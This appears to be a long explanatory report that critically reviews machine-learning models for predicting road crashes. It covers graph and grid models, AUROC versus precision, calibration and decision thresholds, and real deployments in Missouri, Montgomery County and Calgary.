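In *TAP*, Huang, Hooi and Shu (2023) used road maps of American cities to test whether information about a junction's surroundings helps a model predict if the junction had any crash between 2016 and 2021. In Miami, XGBoost had an AUROC of 53 percent, an ordinary neural network 61 percent, a basic graph network 69 percent, and the researchers' own model, which also uses the angles between roads, 85 percent.

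The gap arises partly because the models had different information. Huang and colleagues explain that XGBoost and the ordinary network could learn only from local features, and their dataset describes a junction itself only by its type and the number of roads that meet there. The dataset records lanes and speed limits for roads, but an analyst could have added those of the adjoining roads to XGBoost's table as extra columns. The result is good evidence that surroundings matter, but weaker evidence that a city needs a graph network to use them.

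### The multi-state benchmark

Nippani, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Graph Neural Networks for Road Safety Modeling*. They collected 9 million official crash records from eight American states, matched each crash to a road, and trained models to predict crashes on each road in each month. They tested the models on later years than those used for training, which the Texas study did not do. They reported an average error of less than 22 percent of the actual crash count and an AUROC above 87 percent.

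The 22 percent error seems too low for something as random as crashes, and it may cover only roads that had a crash. The actual counts behind that percentage average between 1.14 and 2.27 crashes per road, depending on the state. Delaware's average is 1.23, but the state had 2,763 crashes a month on 116,196 roads, or about 0.02 per road, so the averages must cover only roads that had a crash. If the errors cover the same roads, always predicting one crash would give an average error of 0.36 crashes, compared with about 0.3 for the graph networks. A city can't limit its forecasts to roads that will have a crash, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will.

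The AUROC is more informative, but it doesn't reflect how rare crashes are. About 10 percent of the roads that the best version flagged had a crash that month. Nippani and colleagues report 85 percent recall in their text, but their detailed results for that version average 75 percent.

The benchmark also suggests that more complex models do not necessarily do better. GraphSAGE, a fairly simple graph network, did about as well as networks with several times as many parameters. The researchers attribute this to how few roads have crashes, which leaves too little data to fit a larger model.

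They also removed groups of features to see which mattered. Removing the structure of the road network cut AUROC by 6.9 percent, while removing traffic cut it by only 1.2 percent. The smaller drop is weak evidence that traffic matters little, because only four of the states had usable traffic counts, and those covered between 1 and 3 percent of their roads. Well-connected roads tend to carry more traffic, so the network's structure probably served as a proxy for the missing counts.

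### Adding satellite images

A successor to the benchmark, released in December 2025, added a satellite image of every junction. *Learning Multimodal Embeddings for Traffic Accident Prediction and Causal Estimation* (Zhang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used about a million images from six states, with each image covering an area 200 metres across. An image can show sharp bends, nearby buildings and other features that road databases often omit. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and another network combines these with the numbers from the graph. The average AUROC was 90.1 percent, which the researchers describe as a gain of 3.7 percent over graph networks alone.

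The detailed results for one type of graph network, before and after adding images, show how little a high AUROC reveals about false alarms:

| State | AUROC without images | AUROC with images | Precision without images | Precision with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 91.6% | 96.4% | 45.9% | 67.0% |
| Massachusetts | 85.7% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Maryland | 85.9% | 88.7% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
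| Nevada | 93.5% | 94.5% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Montana | 79.6% | 87.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Iowa | 85.3% | 88.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

In Iowa, the model with images had an AUROC of 88 percent, but only about one in 37 of its flags was correct. Adding images improved the ranking in every state but barely changed precision outside Delaware, and precision fell in Nevada. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models produce many false positives, especially in Montana and Iowa.

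As in Texas, part of the model's score in Delaware comes from comparing roads that are easy to rank by risk. Its AUROC was 92 percent among residential roads but only about 80 percent among motorways and 79 percent among primary roads. A city that already knows its main roads are its most dangerous would gain less from the model than the overall score implies.

Graph models usually fail by raising false alarms, at least at the thresholds these researchers used. The models mix each junction's numbers with its neighbours', which can add to the false alarms by giving a quiet side street next to a dangerous main road too high a score.

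### Grid models over space and time

The benchmark forecasts risk by the month, but an ambulance service needs forecasts for shorter periods. Grid models provide these by dividing a city into square cells and time into short steps. They take a map of crashes, weather and traffic in every cell for each past step, and predict a map of risk for the next step. The task resembles predicting the next frame of a video, and the methods are similar.

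*Toward an Integrated Cross-Urban Accident Prevention System* (Fang, Shao and colleagues, January 2026) describes a typical example, MLA-STNet. The model forecasts risk an hour ahead for 243 cells in New York and 197 in Chicago, each two kilometres across. One branch combines the numbers for each cell with those of the eight cells around it, then processes each cell's history in two ways. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant recent steps, while a component called Mamba updates a summary of the whole sequence at every step. A second branch links places with similar road connections, past crashes or land use, even if they are far apart. The model then merges the outputs of the two branches into a single map. It uses the same parameters for both cities.

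Fang and colleagues tested the model on crashes from New York in 2013 and Chicago in 2016. Its recall, the share of hotspots it identified, was 34.9 percent in New York and 23.9 percent in Chicago. The best competing model, MG-STNet, which the researchers trained on each city separately, had recall of 34.8 and 22.1 percent. The paper's claim of up to 8 percent higher recall is the relative increase in Chicago, where the gap was 1.8 percentage points. In the hours when crashes are most frequent, MG-STNet had slightly higher recall in both cities.

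The researchers also added random noise to the inputs and found that the results hardly changed. This may mean that the model is robust, as they conclude, or that the recent data contributes little and the model mostly reproduces each cell's usual pattern. Comparing the model with a simple table of average crashes for each cell and each hour of the week would help settle this, but they did not make that comparison.

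The Chicago data may also be unreliable. Like the data Huang and colleagues used, it comes from US-Accidents, a public dataset built from live traffic feeds. Nippani and colleagues chose official records instead, because those feeds cover only certain times of day and users have reported errors in the start and end times. Timing errors matter more for hourly forecasts than for monthly ones.

Fang and colleagues make much larger claims about how people could use the model. They write that planners could use its maps to prioritise work on particular corridors, and that emergency services could place crews in advance across both cities in the same hour. They tested neither use. The study measured forecast accuracy on old data and did not simulate ambulances, response times or road works. It could not have tested coordination between the cities, because the New York data is three years older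 than the Chicago data and the researchers matched the two only by hour of the week. They also describe the two cities' forecasts as calibrated on a common scale but report no measure of calibration.

A forecast for the next hour is also of little help in planning for the next ten years, and an engineer can't use a risk estimate for a four-square-kilometre cell to decide which of its many junctions to rebuild.

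Grid models tend to fail because most cells have no crashes most of the time. A model can keep its average error low by spreading a little risk over a wide area, which produces a plausible map with no clear hotspots. Fang and colleagues show this in maps from three rival models. Cell boundaries are also arbitrary, so a dangerous junction on a boundary may have its crashes split between two cells.

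### Learned models against the regression

None of these five studies compares a learned model with a well-built safety performance function, with or without an empirical Bayes correction. The Texas regression was poor, and the other four studies did not include a negative binomial regression. They mostly compared neural networks with each other, so they show which network is best but not that a city needs one.

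Some evidence favours learned models. Charm and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which a neural network predicted crash counts more accurately than negative binomial regression. Learned models can also use satellite images and hourly data, which are hard to fit into a regression. But they can be little or no better than simple methods, such as the rule that always predicts one crash.

A fair comparison would give the machine-learning model and the regression the same features and treat traffic as exposure in the regression. It would also use empirical Bayes to combine the regression's estimates with each site's own crash record. It would score both models on later years and report results separately for main roads and side streets, so that neither model scores well just by predicting more crashes on busy roads.

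Whether a learned model improves on a simpler method probably depends on the use. For ranking junctions by crash risk over five years, traffic volume and each site's crash record probably contain most of the useful information, so a learned model may add little. For predicting crashes in the next hour, a standard safety performance function is little help because it gives the same estimate at 3 a.m. as at 5 p.m. A learned model for that use should be compared with a table of hourly crash averages.

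Computing time also matters if accuracy is similar. In Texas, the regression took 14 minutes and the random forest took 508. LightGBM, a faster boosting method, nearly matched the forest's accuracy in 19 minutes. The regression's larger advantage is that an engineer can read its coefficients and notice if one makes no sense.

### Why a good prediction may be bad advice

Agencies often want to know why a model gives a junction a high risk estimate. Attribution scores can help explain this by measuring how much each feature contributes to the output. Charm and colleagues calculated one kind of score by shuffling a feature's values among the junctions and measuring how much the forest's errors grew. They calculated another by changing one feature at every junction, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring how much the average prediction changed.

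The traffic-light feature ranked highest on the first measure. On the second, switching it quadrupled the number of crashes the forest predicted. An agency that mistook this for the effect of traffic lights on crashes could decide to remove them.

The more likely explanation is that engineers put lights at busy junctions, which have more crashes anyway. Traffic would then be a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether a junction has lights and how many crashes happen there. The models included traffic volume, but only as an estimated daily average, and lights are also more common at junctions that are complicated or have many pedestrians. When the researchers set the feature to show lights at a quiet rural crossroads, the forest had few real examples of quiet rural crossroads with lights, so its prediction reflected the busy urban junctions that do have them.

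Attribution scores can also differ between models that predict about equally well. Being in a rural area lowered the predicted number of crashes in XGBoost but raised it in the random forest, though their R² scores were almost identical. When features carry overlapping information, models can use them differently without losing accuracy.

Charm and colleagues put more trust in the regression's effects because regression comes with tests of statistical significance. But those tests only show whether an association is likely to be due to chance. They don't remove confounding, and this regression also fitted the data worst of the models. One of its reported effects, that rural junctions had 137 percent fewer crashes than those in large cities, is impossible because a count can't fall by more than 100 percent.

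Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate causes more directly. They paired each stretch of motorway with the road of another type that was most similar according to their model's numbers, and compared the crashes. The motorways had 21.9 percent more crashes, averaged over the six states. Matching roads this way is better than reading causes off attribution scores, but it works only if the paired roads are alike in everything else that affects crashes. Traffic counts were available for less than 4 percent of the roads in any state, so many of the pairs may have carried very different amounts of traffic. The estimates also varied widely with the method of adjustment. For Delaware, three methods gave motorway effects of 18, 26 and 38 percent. The researchers advise reading the estimates as "approximate associations".

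If crashes are more frequent near traffic lights, an ambulance service can place a crew near them whatever the reason. A highway agency needs to know the reason, because it intends to change the road and has to predict what the change will do.

The best evidence for that comes from places where an agency has already made the change, and empirical Bayes is useful here too. Suppose the agency closes most of the driveways on the example segment, and crashes fall from 10 to 6 the next year. The expected number without the closures was 8, so 25 percent is a better estimate of the reduction than 40 percent. To separate the effect of the closures from anything else that changed that year, such as lighter traffic, the agency also has to check what happened on similar segments that it left alone.

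## Testing the predictions: misses, false alarms and calibration

A crash-risk model can do well on a standard test and still be of little use to anyone who has to act on its predictions. At its lower threshold, the example city's model catches 90 percent of crashes and flags 10 percent of crash-free segment-and-hour pairs. At its higher threshold, it catches 50 percent of crashes and flags 0.5 percent of crash-free pairs. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of crashes caught against the share of crash-free pairs flagged. Joining the model's two points to the corners of that graph with straight lines gives an area of about 92 percent, which would please most researchers. Yet the model's precision, the share of flagged pairs that have a crash, is only 0.9 percent at the lower threshold and 9 percent at the higher one.

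AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the number of quiet cases. Suppose the city starts forecasting every six minutes instead of every hour, which gives it ten times as many quiet cases and the same 60 crashes. If the model still catches 90 percent of crashes and flags 10 percent of quiet cases, its AUROC stays the same, but it raises ten times as many false alarms and its precision falls to about 0.09 percent.

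### What a good score means at the real base rate

*High-Resolution Road Vehicle Collision Prediction for the City of Montreal* (Hébert, Guédon and colleagues, 2019) describes a task close to the example city's, forecasting collisions hour by hour on 44,111 road segments averaging 124 metres in length. The model detected 85 percent of collisions with a false positive rate of 13 percent.

The data covered about 2.3 billion combinations of road segment and hour and included 134,489 collisions with a usable time and place, or about one collision per 17,000 combinations. The researchers kept every collision but only a random 0.1 percent of the combinations without one, because processing them all would have taken a great deal of computation. The reported rates imply a precision of about 28 percent in that sample, but only about 0.04 percent, or one correct flag in 2,600, across the whole island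 and every hour. The model would flag about 5,700 segments each hour to catch two collisions.

Hébert and colleagues write that a model like theirs cannot predict whether a collision will happen, only where and when the risk is well above average. The cases their model flags are about 6.5 times as likely as the average case to have a collision. That might justify a general warning to drivers on an icy evening, but not sending a patrol car to each flagged street.

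A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, shows this problem directly. Random flagging gives a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline for the example city's curve is 0.1 percent. Moving from the city's higher threshold to its lower one catches 24 more crashes a day and adds 5,718 flags, or about 238 for each extra crash.

Another useful measure is the share of crashes that occur in the 1 percent of cases with the highest predicted risk. In the example city, that is 600 segment-and-hour pairs a day, or 25 an hour. The model's 330 riskiest pairs already contain 30 of the 60 crashes, so the top 1 percent contains at least half of them, while a random 1 percent would contain fewer than one on average. This measure is close to what an agency needs to know if it can only attend to a fixed number of places.

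Recall alone can mislead, because lowering the threshold raises it. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* tested models that identify fatal-crash sites from satellite images of Texas. The best existing model had an AUROC of 86 percent but found only 45 percent of the sites. The new model found 53 percent, an improvement the researchers stress, but its AUROC was less than one percentage point higher and its precision was lower. Every model used a threshold of 0.5, so part of the gain may come from the new model giving generally higher scores, and a lower threshold would have raised the old model's recall too. When the researchers averaged three training runs of each model, the gap in recall shrank to two points and the old model had the higher AUROC.

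Readers also have to check how each paper defines its measures. "AP" usually stands for average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), which predicts collisions seconds ahead, uses it for the share of correct predictions within a given interval before a crash. This share is calculated only on crash cases, so it does not account for false alarms. The paper also reports an AUROC, using five non-crash cases for every crash. That ratio does not distort the AUROC if the researchers chose the cases at random, but precision measured on the same sample would be far higher than in real traffic.

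### Why balanced training inflates probabilities

When crashes are very rare, a model can keep its training error low by hardly ever predicting one. Researchers therefore often train models on a sample in which crashes are much more common than in reality. Hébert and colleagues tried a balanced random forest, which trains each tree on similar numbers of crashes and non-crashes by discarding most of the non-crashes. It did not perform significantly better than an ordinary random forest.

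Training on such a sample inflates the model's probabilities, but a simple correction exists. It uses odds, which are the probability of a crash divided by the probability of no crash. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a crash equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence, such as rain or heavy traffic. That factor measures how much more common the evidence is before crashes than in quiet cases. Changing the mix of crashes and quiet cases changes the base-rate odds but leaves the evidence factor alone. So:

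true odds = model odds × (real base-rate odds / sample odds)

Suppose the example city trains its model on a half-and-half sample, and the model gives a pair a 90 percent probability of a crash. The model's odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The overall odds of a crash are 1 in the sample but 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001, in the city. The corrected odds are therefore about 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, a probability of about 0.9 percent.

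If researchers keep every crash but only a fraction of the cases without one, they can correct a model's predictions by multiplying the predicted odds by that fraction. In Montreal the fraction was 0.1 percent, so a predicted crash probability of 90 percent from a model trained on that sample would be corrected to about 0.9 percent.

Sampling can greatly distort predicted crash probabilities even when the sample is far from balanced. Shew (2012), in *Transferability and Robustness of Predictive Models*, used ten non-crash cases for each crash to predict crashes on Californian freeways. Shew notes that crashes would make up less than 0.001 percent of cases at their real frequency. At that base rate, a predicted crash probability of 90 percent would correspond to an actual probability of less than 0.1 percent.

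The correction assumes that the researchers chose the quiet cases at random and that the model's probabilities were right for the sample. It fails if they matched each crash with quiet cases from the same road at the same hour, because the model then cannot learn how the road and the hour affect risk. Tests of ranking will not reveal that the correction is missing, because it changes the probabilities but not their order.

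### Checking the probabilities

A correction still has to be checked against what happens, usually with a reliability diagram. An analyst groups the predictions by predicted probability, then plots each group's average predicted probability against the share of its cases that ended in a crash. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

Here is what the example city might find after 30 days, with its pairs grouped by the model's two thresholds:

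| Stated risk | Pairs | Average stated probability | Crashes expected | Crashes recorded | Share with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 9,900 | 12% | 1,188 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Middle | 171,540 | 0.3% | 515 | 720 | 0.42% |
| Lowest | 1,618,560 | 0.006% | 97 | 180 | 0.011% |
| All | 1,800,000 | 0.1% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.1% |

The model predicted 1,800 crashes in total, the same number the city recorded, so comparing the totals would reveal no error. But the model overstates the highest risks by about a third and understates the lowest by almost half. Statisticians call such a model overconfident, because its probabilities are too extreme. On an ordinary reliability diagram, two of the three points would almost overlap near zero, so the analyst should use logarithmic scales for rare events.

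The calibration error here is only 0.03 percentage points, but that is almost a third of the base rate.

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to separate risky cases from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a crash, 0 for no crash), and lower scores are better. Giving every pair in the city the same probability of 0.1 percent would score 0.000999. If each group's average probability is used as the forecast for all its pairs, the city's model scores about 0.000958. That is only 4 percent better, even though the model finds half the crashes in about half a percent of the pairs. Perfectly recalibrating the three groups would raise the improvement only from 4.1 to 4.6 percent. Almost all of the score comes from crashes that no model could have predicted with confidence.

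Brier scores from different studies are not comparable for the same reason. The best single model in the satellite study scored 0.121. If fatal-crash sites had been as rare in its test data as crashes are in the example city, a constant forecast would have scored more than 100 times better. Fatal-crash sites were clearly far more common in the test data, so even a well-calibrated score from that model would not be the probability of a crash on a real road.

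The city can improve its probabilities by recalibration, which means adjusting them to fit recorded outcomes without retraining the model. Rafe and Das name logistic scaling and isotonic regression among the standard methods. Logistic scaling works with the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The analyst estimates a and b from past predictions and outcomes. The correction for a balanced sample is the special case in which b is 1. If the model is overconfident, b is below 1. With a = −0.55 and b = 0.88, the city's stated 12 percent becomes 9.1 percent and its 0.006 percent becomes 0.011 percent, both of which match the records. Its 0.3 percent becomes 0.35 percent, still below the observed 0.42 percent. Isotonic regression would fit the middle group better because it allows any adjustment that preserves the order of the predictions, but with few crashes it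 can fit chance variation. With either method, the city should check the adjusted predictions on days it did not use to fit the adjustment.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be well calibrated over a whole city and wrong for particular people, places or times. Suppose it predicts a 1 percent crash risk for 10,000 daytime pairs and 10,000 night-time pairs, and 50 of the daytime pairs and 150 of the night-time pairs have a crash. The overall crash rate is 1 percent, as predicted. But the rate is 0.5 percent by day and 1.5 percent at night, so a city using the model would send too much help by day and too little at night.

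The city should therefore draw separate reliability diagrams for day and night and for each district. It should also check predictions separately for crashes that injure pedestrians and for severe crashes. If the model predicts only the chance of any crash, the city needs a second model to estimate how likely a crash is to injure a pedestrian or kill someone. Small groups have few crashes, so an apparent difference between predicted and observed rates may be due to chance. All these checks also rely on police records, which are incomplete, most of all for cyclists.

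Errors can also cluster at particular places, which an average over the whole freeway would not show. Shew found an unusually high rate of false alarms where US-101 meets the I-680 and I-280 freeways, and unusually many misses at two other sites. Shew suggests using such findings to refine a model before or during deployment.

### From a probability to a decision

Someone still has to decide how high a probability is high enough to act on. That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If the city acts on a case with crash probability p, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, which gives:

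p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose a patrol visit costs $100, an average crash costs $10,000, and a visit always prevents the crash. A false alarm wastes $100. A miss costs $9,900, because the crash happens but the city saves the $100 visit. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 9,900), or 1 percent. The city should act on the highest group in the table above, where 9.1 percent of pairs had a crash, and generally not on the others.

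The formula works only if the probabilities are right. If the city forgets to correct a model trained on a half-and-half sample, a predicted risk of 1 percent corresponds to a true risk of 0.001 percent. That is below the average risk of the lowest group, so the city would send patrols almost everywhere. With a smaller error, such as overstating risks fourfold, the model will still give 1.2 percent to a pair whose true risk is 0.3 percent. The city will then spend $100 on a visit that prevents an expected $30 of harm.

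The assumption that a visit always prevents the crash is unrealistic. If it prevents only one in five, acting on a real danger saves an average of $2,000, so a miss costs $1,900 and the threshold rises to 5 percent. If patrols prevent nothing, no probability justifies sending one. Testing the predictions cannot show how many crashes patrols prevent, because it doesn't measure how patrols affect drivers. The formula also assumes that the city can act on every case above the threshold. If it has only five patrol cars, it should send them to the five places where they would save the most, which makes the practical threshold higher.

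### Testing on another year or another city

A test should resemble the model's intended use. If a city wants to forecast next year's crashes, it should train the model on earlier years and test it on a later one. If it wants predictions for roads with no crash history, it should hold out whole districts for testing. A random split does neither, and it can put 8 a.m. on a snowy Tuesday in the training data and 9 a.m. on the same street in the test data, so the training data already include most of the conditions the model is tested on.

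A related problem is leakage, where a model gets information in testing that it would not have in use. In Montreal, one of the most important predictors was the number of collisions on the same segment in previous years, which a live system would also have. But if an analyst counted collisions over the entire dataset, each crash in the test would be part of its own input, and the model would seem far better than it is. Weather can cause milder leakage. Hébert and colleagues used weather measured at the hour of each collision, while a live system predicting the next day's collisions would have only a weather forecast.

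Inaccurate crash times can cause leakage too. Shew's models used traffic readings from the minutes before each crash. If police record a crash 20 minutes late, readings labelled "15 minutes before" come from after it, when traffic has backed up. The model then learns to detect crashes that have already happened. In the Korean taxi study described earlier, police times were off by 29 minutes on average, so this is a realistic worry for any model that relies on crash times being accurate to within minutes.

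Shew also tested whether a model built for one road works on another, using 16 months of crashes on four freeway corridors near San Jose. Shew fitted the models to northbound US-101. The simplest model used traffic readings from the nearest detector station on each side of a location, and the most complex used the nearest three on each side. The table shows the share of crashes that fell in the riskiest 30 percent of cases, which would be 30 percent if the cases were chosen at random.

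| Stations on each side | US-101 northbound (used for fitting) | US-101 southbound | I-880 northbound | I-880 southbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53.5% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| Two | 57.5% | 51.1% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| Three | 61.7% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 52.7% |

The most complex model performed best on the road it was trained on and worst on all three others. On northbound I-880 it was only a little better than chance. An agency that chose a model by its score on the training road would have picked the wrong one to share with neighbouring agencies.

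Differences between the roads explain only part of that drop. Shew calculated the US-101 figures on the same crashes used to fit the models, and chose the best of 30 models by those figures. The three-station model has 15 traffic variables and the simplest has seven, so the three-station model could more easily fit quirks of the sample. It might also have done worse on later crashes on US-101. Testing it on a later year of US-101 data would have shown how much of the drop came from changing roads.

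Cities can differ in both when crashes happen and how often. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, New York's crashes peak in the morning and evening, while Chicago has a sharper evening peak and a weaker morning one. New York also had about 0.069 recorded crashes per grid cell per hour, against 0.038 in Chicago. A model calibrated in New York would therefore overstate Chicago's average risk by about 80 percent if nothing else differed. Recalibrating on local data could correct the average, but the model would still predict too strong a morning peak. Fang and colleagues trained their model on both cities together, so their results do not show how it would perform in a city outside its training data.

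### Missouri's I-270 pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, Missouri's transportation department tried several prediction and detection tools on the freeways around St. Louis as part of rebuilding a stretch of Interstate 270. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the pilot, *Machine Learning Tool Accurately Predicted 86 Percent of Incidents* (2025), states that in July 2023 the algorithm correctly predicted 790 of 922 incidents and that the other 132 were false positives.

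The 86 percent figure is precision, not recall, so it does not show how many incidents the system missed. The state's final evaluation, the Missouri Department of Transportation's *I-270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiative* (2024), shows that all 922 alerts came from software that uses live camera feeds to detect things already happening, such as stopped vehicles, pedestrians and congestion. None of them were crash predictions, and more than half of the 790 correct alerts were for congestion or slow traffic.

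A separate tool was designed to predict crashes. For most of the pilot, it marked risky stretches of freeway 24 hours ahead, each with a direction of travel and usually a three-hour window. In July 2023 it showed operators 904 of these risk areas, and 5.4 percent of them had a crash in the predicted direction of travel. In October the figure was 10.9 percent, the highest of the pilot.

The doubling is less impressive because the supplier had also cut the number of risk areas to 367, so the number that had a crash fell from about 49 in July to about 40 in October. The evaluation does not report recall, but if the risk areas covered the same roads as the crashes that the evaluators counted in those months, recall was roughly 15 percent in July and 9 percent in October. However, the October areas lasted only one hour, which makes a correct prediction harder. The tool had also begun to use current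 data, which may have made it easier. One month with about 40 correct predictions is not enough to tell how much the tool had improved.

Readers also need the base rate to judge these figures. The region's interstates average about 10,500 crashes a year over 237 miles, or about 0.8 crashes per 100 miles in each direction in an average three-hour period. If the July risk areas were a mile long, 5.4 percent would be about seven times the average, but if they were five miles long, it would be only about 1.4 times. The evaluation does not compare the tool with an average stretch of road or with a simple table of past crashes.

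The regional figure also doesn't show that, for a long time, the tool marked almost no risk areas on most of Interstate 44, one of the area's busiest roads. It looked for clusters of past crashes, and those on I-44 were more scattered. It would therefore have missed nearly all crashes on those stretches.

Missouri acted on none of the crash predictions, citing low accuracy and too few staff. One manager told the evaluators that the predictions would need to be 100 percent accurate to act on, and that experienced staff already knew where to wait. No crash forecast will be that accurate, and the cost formula does not require it. With the example city's costs, and patrols that prevent one crash in five, the threshold would be 5 percent, well below 10.9 percent.

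The pilot's third tool detected crashes after they happened, using data from connected cars, the navigation app Waze and other sources. Of 320 crashes in July 2023, it reported 157 first and 26 at the same time as the department's other tools, such as police radio and camera operators. The other tools reported the remaining 137 first, according to the state's evaluation, but the federal summary omits this. The region's interstates average about 253 fatal and serious-injury crashes a year, so the 320 crashes in one month cannot all have been that severe, although the U.S. Department of Transportation states that the evaluation covered only such crashes.

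The camera software's false alerts rose towards the end of the pilot, from 5 percent in April 2023 to 14 percent in July and 20 percent in October. The federal summary attributes the July increase to a change in camera settings, but it omits the October figure and describes July as the last reported month. According to the state's evaluation, most of the false alerts came from cameras that were not in their preset position or from detections at night. Operators turn the cameras to look at incidents, and the software then misreads the new view.

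Without the alerts from moved cameras, only 4 percent of October's alerts were false, and the evaluators did not consider the problem detrimental to the technology's overall performance. But turning cameras is part of an operator's job, and the cameras were often moved, so control room staff had to deal with a false alert share of 20 percent.

A later federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Incident Identification System for Missouri’s I-270 Corridor Reduced Incident Response Times* (2026), reports that the combined tools could return up to 16.81 times their cost. That figure assumes that 20 percent of the crash predictions are right, almost twice the best result measured, and that police patrol 30 percent of the risk areas. The state's own estimate, which assumes that 10.9 percent of the predictions are right, is a return of 11.42 times the cost.

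Even the lower estimate uses precision where it should use recall. To estimate how many crashes patrols would prevent, the evaluators multiplied all 10,535 annual crashes by 10.9 percent, then by the 30 percent of areas patrolled, then by a 20 percent reduction taken from a study of police patrols in Nashville, which gives about 69 crashes a year. But 10.9 percent is the tool's precision, the share of risk areas that had a crash. The calculation should use its recall, the share of crashes that happened in a risk area. At October's rate, the tool would mark about 4,400 areas a year, and about 480 of them would have a crash. Patrolling 30 percent of the marked areas, with the same 20 percent reduction, would prevent about 29 crashes a year, less than half the estimate.

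## City planning: from a risk ranking to road works

City engineers have years to decide which junctions to rebuild, so they can check the model's output before road works begin. Missouri's freeway operators had hours to act on a prediction.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Systemic Safety User Guide* (2024) divides the work into six steps. An agency first ranks the places across its whole network to find those that may need attention, a step called network screening. Engineers then study the crash records and layout of the highest-ranked places to find out what is wrong. They choose a treatment, such as a raised crossing, and compare its expected benefit with its cost. The agency picks the projects that would do the most good within its budget and builds them. Finally, it measures whether crashes fell and uses the result in the next round.

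A crash-risk model mainly helps with the first step, ranking locations by risk. It can rank a junction highest, but someone still has to work out whether the problem there is speed, poor lighting or an error in the data.

### Past crashes or shared risk factors

Agencies have traditionally treated the sites with the most past crashes. Engineers can tailor the remedy to each site, and the public can easily see why the agency chose it. But these projects tend to be expensive, so the agency can afford few of them. The approach is also vulnerable to regression to the mean, because some of the sites will have had many crashes by chance rather than because they are dangerous.

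Past deaths are an especially poor guide to where the next ones will happen. Schneider, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *United States fatal pedestrian crash hot spot locations and characteristics*, searched the American road network for 1,000-metre stretches with six or more fatal pedestrian crashes in eight years. They found 34 for 2001–2008 and 31 for 2009–2016, but only five were on both lists. Rebuilding may have made some of the original 34 safer, but it can't explain the 26 new ones.

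The alternative, which FHWA calls the systemic approach, is to treat places that share features associated with severe crashes, even if nobody has crashed there yet. A distracted driver can drift off a rural road almost anywhere, but is more likely to crash on a bend with a narrow shoulder, and more likely to die if there are trees beside the road. The next such crash will probably happen somewhere else, so putting rumble strips on many similar bends makes more sense than rebuilding one.

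The systemic approach works best with cheap treatments. The National Academies note that expensive improvements are likely to justify their cost only at the few sites with many or very severe crashes, while cheap ones can do so at many kinds of site. But the approach is harder to defend in public, because the agency may be spending money at a junction with no serious crashes while residents near the site of a recent fatal crash are still waiting for improvements.

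### Montgomery County's analysis

Montgomery County, a largely suburban part of Maryland, had more than 59,000 crashes between 2015 and 2019, about 150 of them fatal. The county had sometimes responded to a fatal crash by improving the crash site. Montgomery Planning's *Predictive Safety Analysis Final Report* (2022) describes a systemic alternative that the county's planners developed with researchers at the University of North Carolina.

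The planners built a database of more than 16,000 junctions and 30,000 stretches of road between them. Many crash coordinates marked the place where a police officer had filed the report, so the planners wrote a program that moved each crash to the location in the report's description. They had only about 600 short counts of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, some lasting just two hours, so they used a model to estimate the numbers everywhere else.

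The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Safe System Case Study* counts 170 variables for road segments and 282 for junctions. The planners used a random forest to eliminate about four fifths of these, then fitted safety performance functions with the rest. The function for pedestrians hit at junctions after dark uses only 12 variables, including traffic, the number of lanes and household income.

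The planners fitted separate functions for six types of crash, because crashes that hit pedestrians at night need different remedies from those that hit drivers turning left. These six types made up 31 percent of the county's crashes but 49 percent of those that killed or severely injured someone. They then applied the empirical Bayes method, so the final ranking still depends partly on each site's past crashes.

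According to IIHS, the team identified the 200 highest-risk sites, but the county's own report lists a top 200 for each of six crash types, or up to 1,200 places in total. Montgomery Planning found that 55 percent of deaths and 46 percent of severe injuries happened at top-200 locations. If those figures cover all six lists, more than half of the deaths happened at 2.5 percent or less of the places in the database.

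The figures show that a city treating every place on the model's top-200 lists would still miss 45 percent of the deaths. The true share is probably higher, because the deaths happened in the same years that the planners used to estimate the risks, so some places were on the lists partly because of those fatal crashes. Montgomery Planning cites the figures as evidence that the county must look beyond crash history, but they don't support that conclusion, because the lists came from the new analysis and not from crash history alone.

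The analysis shifted attention towards poorer districts. The county has designated areas with many low-income or minority residents. These areas contain 18 percent of its junctions and 16 percent of its other road segments, but 108 of the top 200 junctions for pedestrian crashes after dark and 134 of the top 200 road segments for crashes in which a vehicle going straight hits a pedestrian. Income itself doesn't cause crashes, and Montgomery Planning thinks the demographic variables probably stand in for street features missing from the database.

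The county's report provides a tool that compares treatments by the crashes they might prevent, the cost per crash prevented and the share of sites in the designated areas. The report doesn't prescribe works at particular sites. In July 2026, IIHS still listed using the analysis to help choose projects as a further step the county could take.

### Calgary's top 50 junctions

In 2016, the Canadian city of Calgary adopted a strategy that aimed for fewer than four pedestrian deaths a year by 2025. In 2025, 15 pedestrians died, according to The Sprawl's *Why are Calgary streets so deadly for pedestrians?*. The city now uses a machine-learning model to help decide which junctions to improve.

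Calgary's model scored more than 17,000 junctions without traffic signals or flashing beacons, according to LiveWire Calgary's *AI adds insight into Calgary’s top 50 high-risk pedestrian intersections*. Its inputs include past crashes, road widths, weather, census data and the distance to schools and transit stops. The city updates the data every six hours and runs the model once a month, though each run takes a week. Frequent updates matter little for planning road works, because the city wouldn't start building until 2028.

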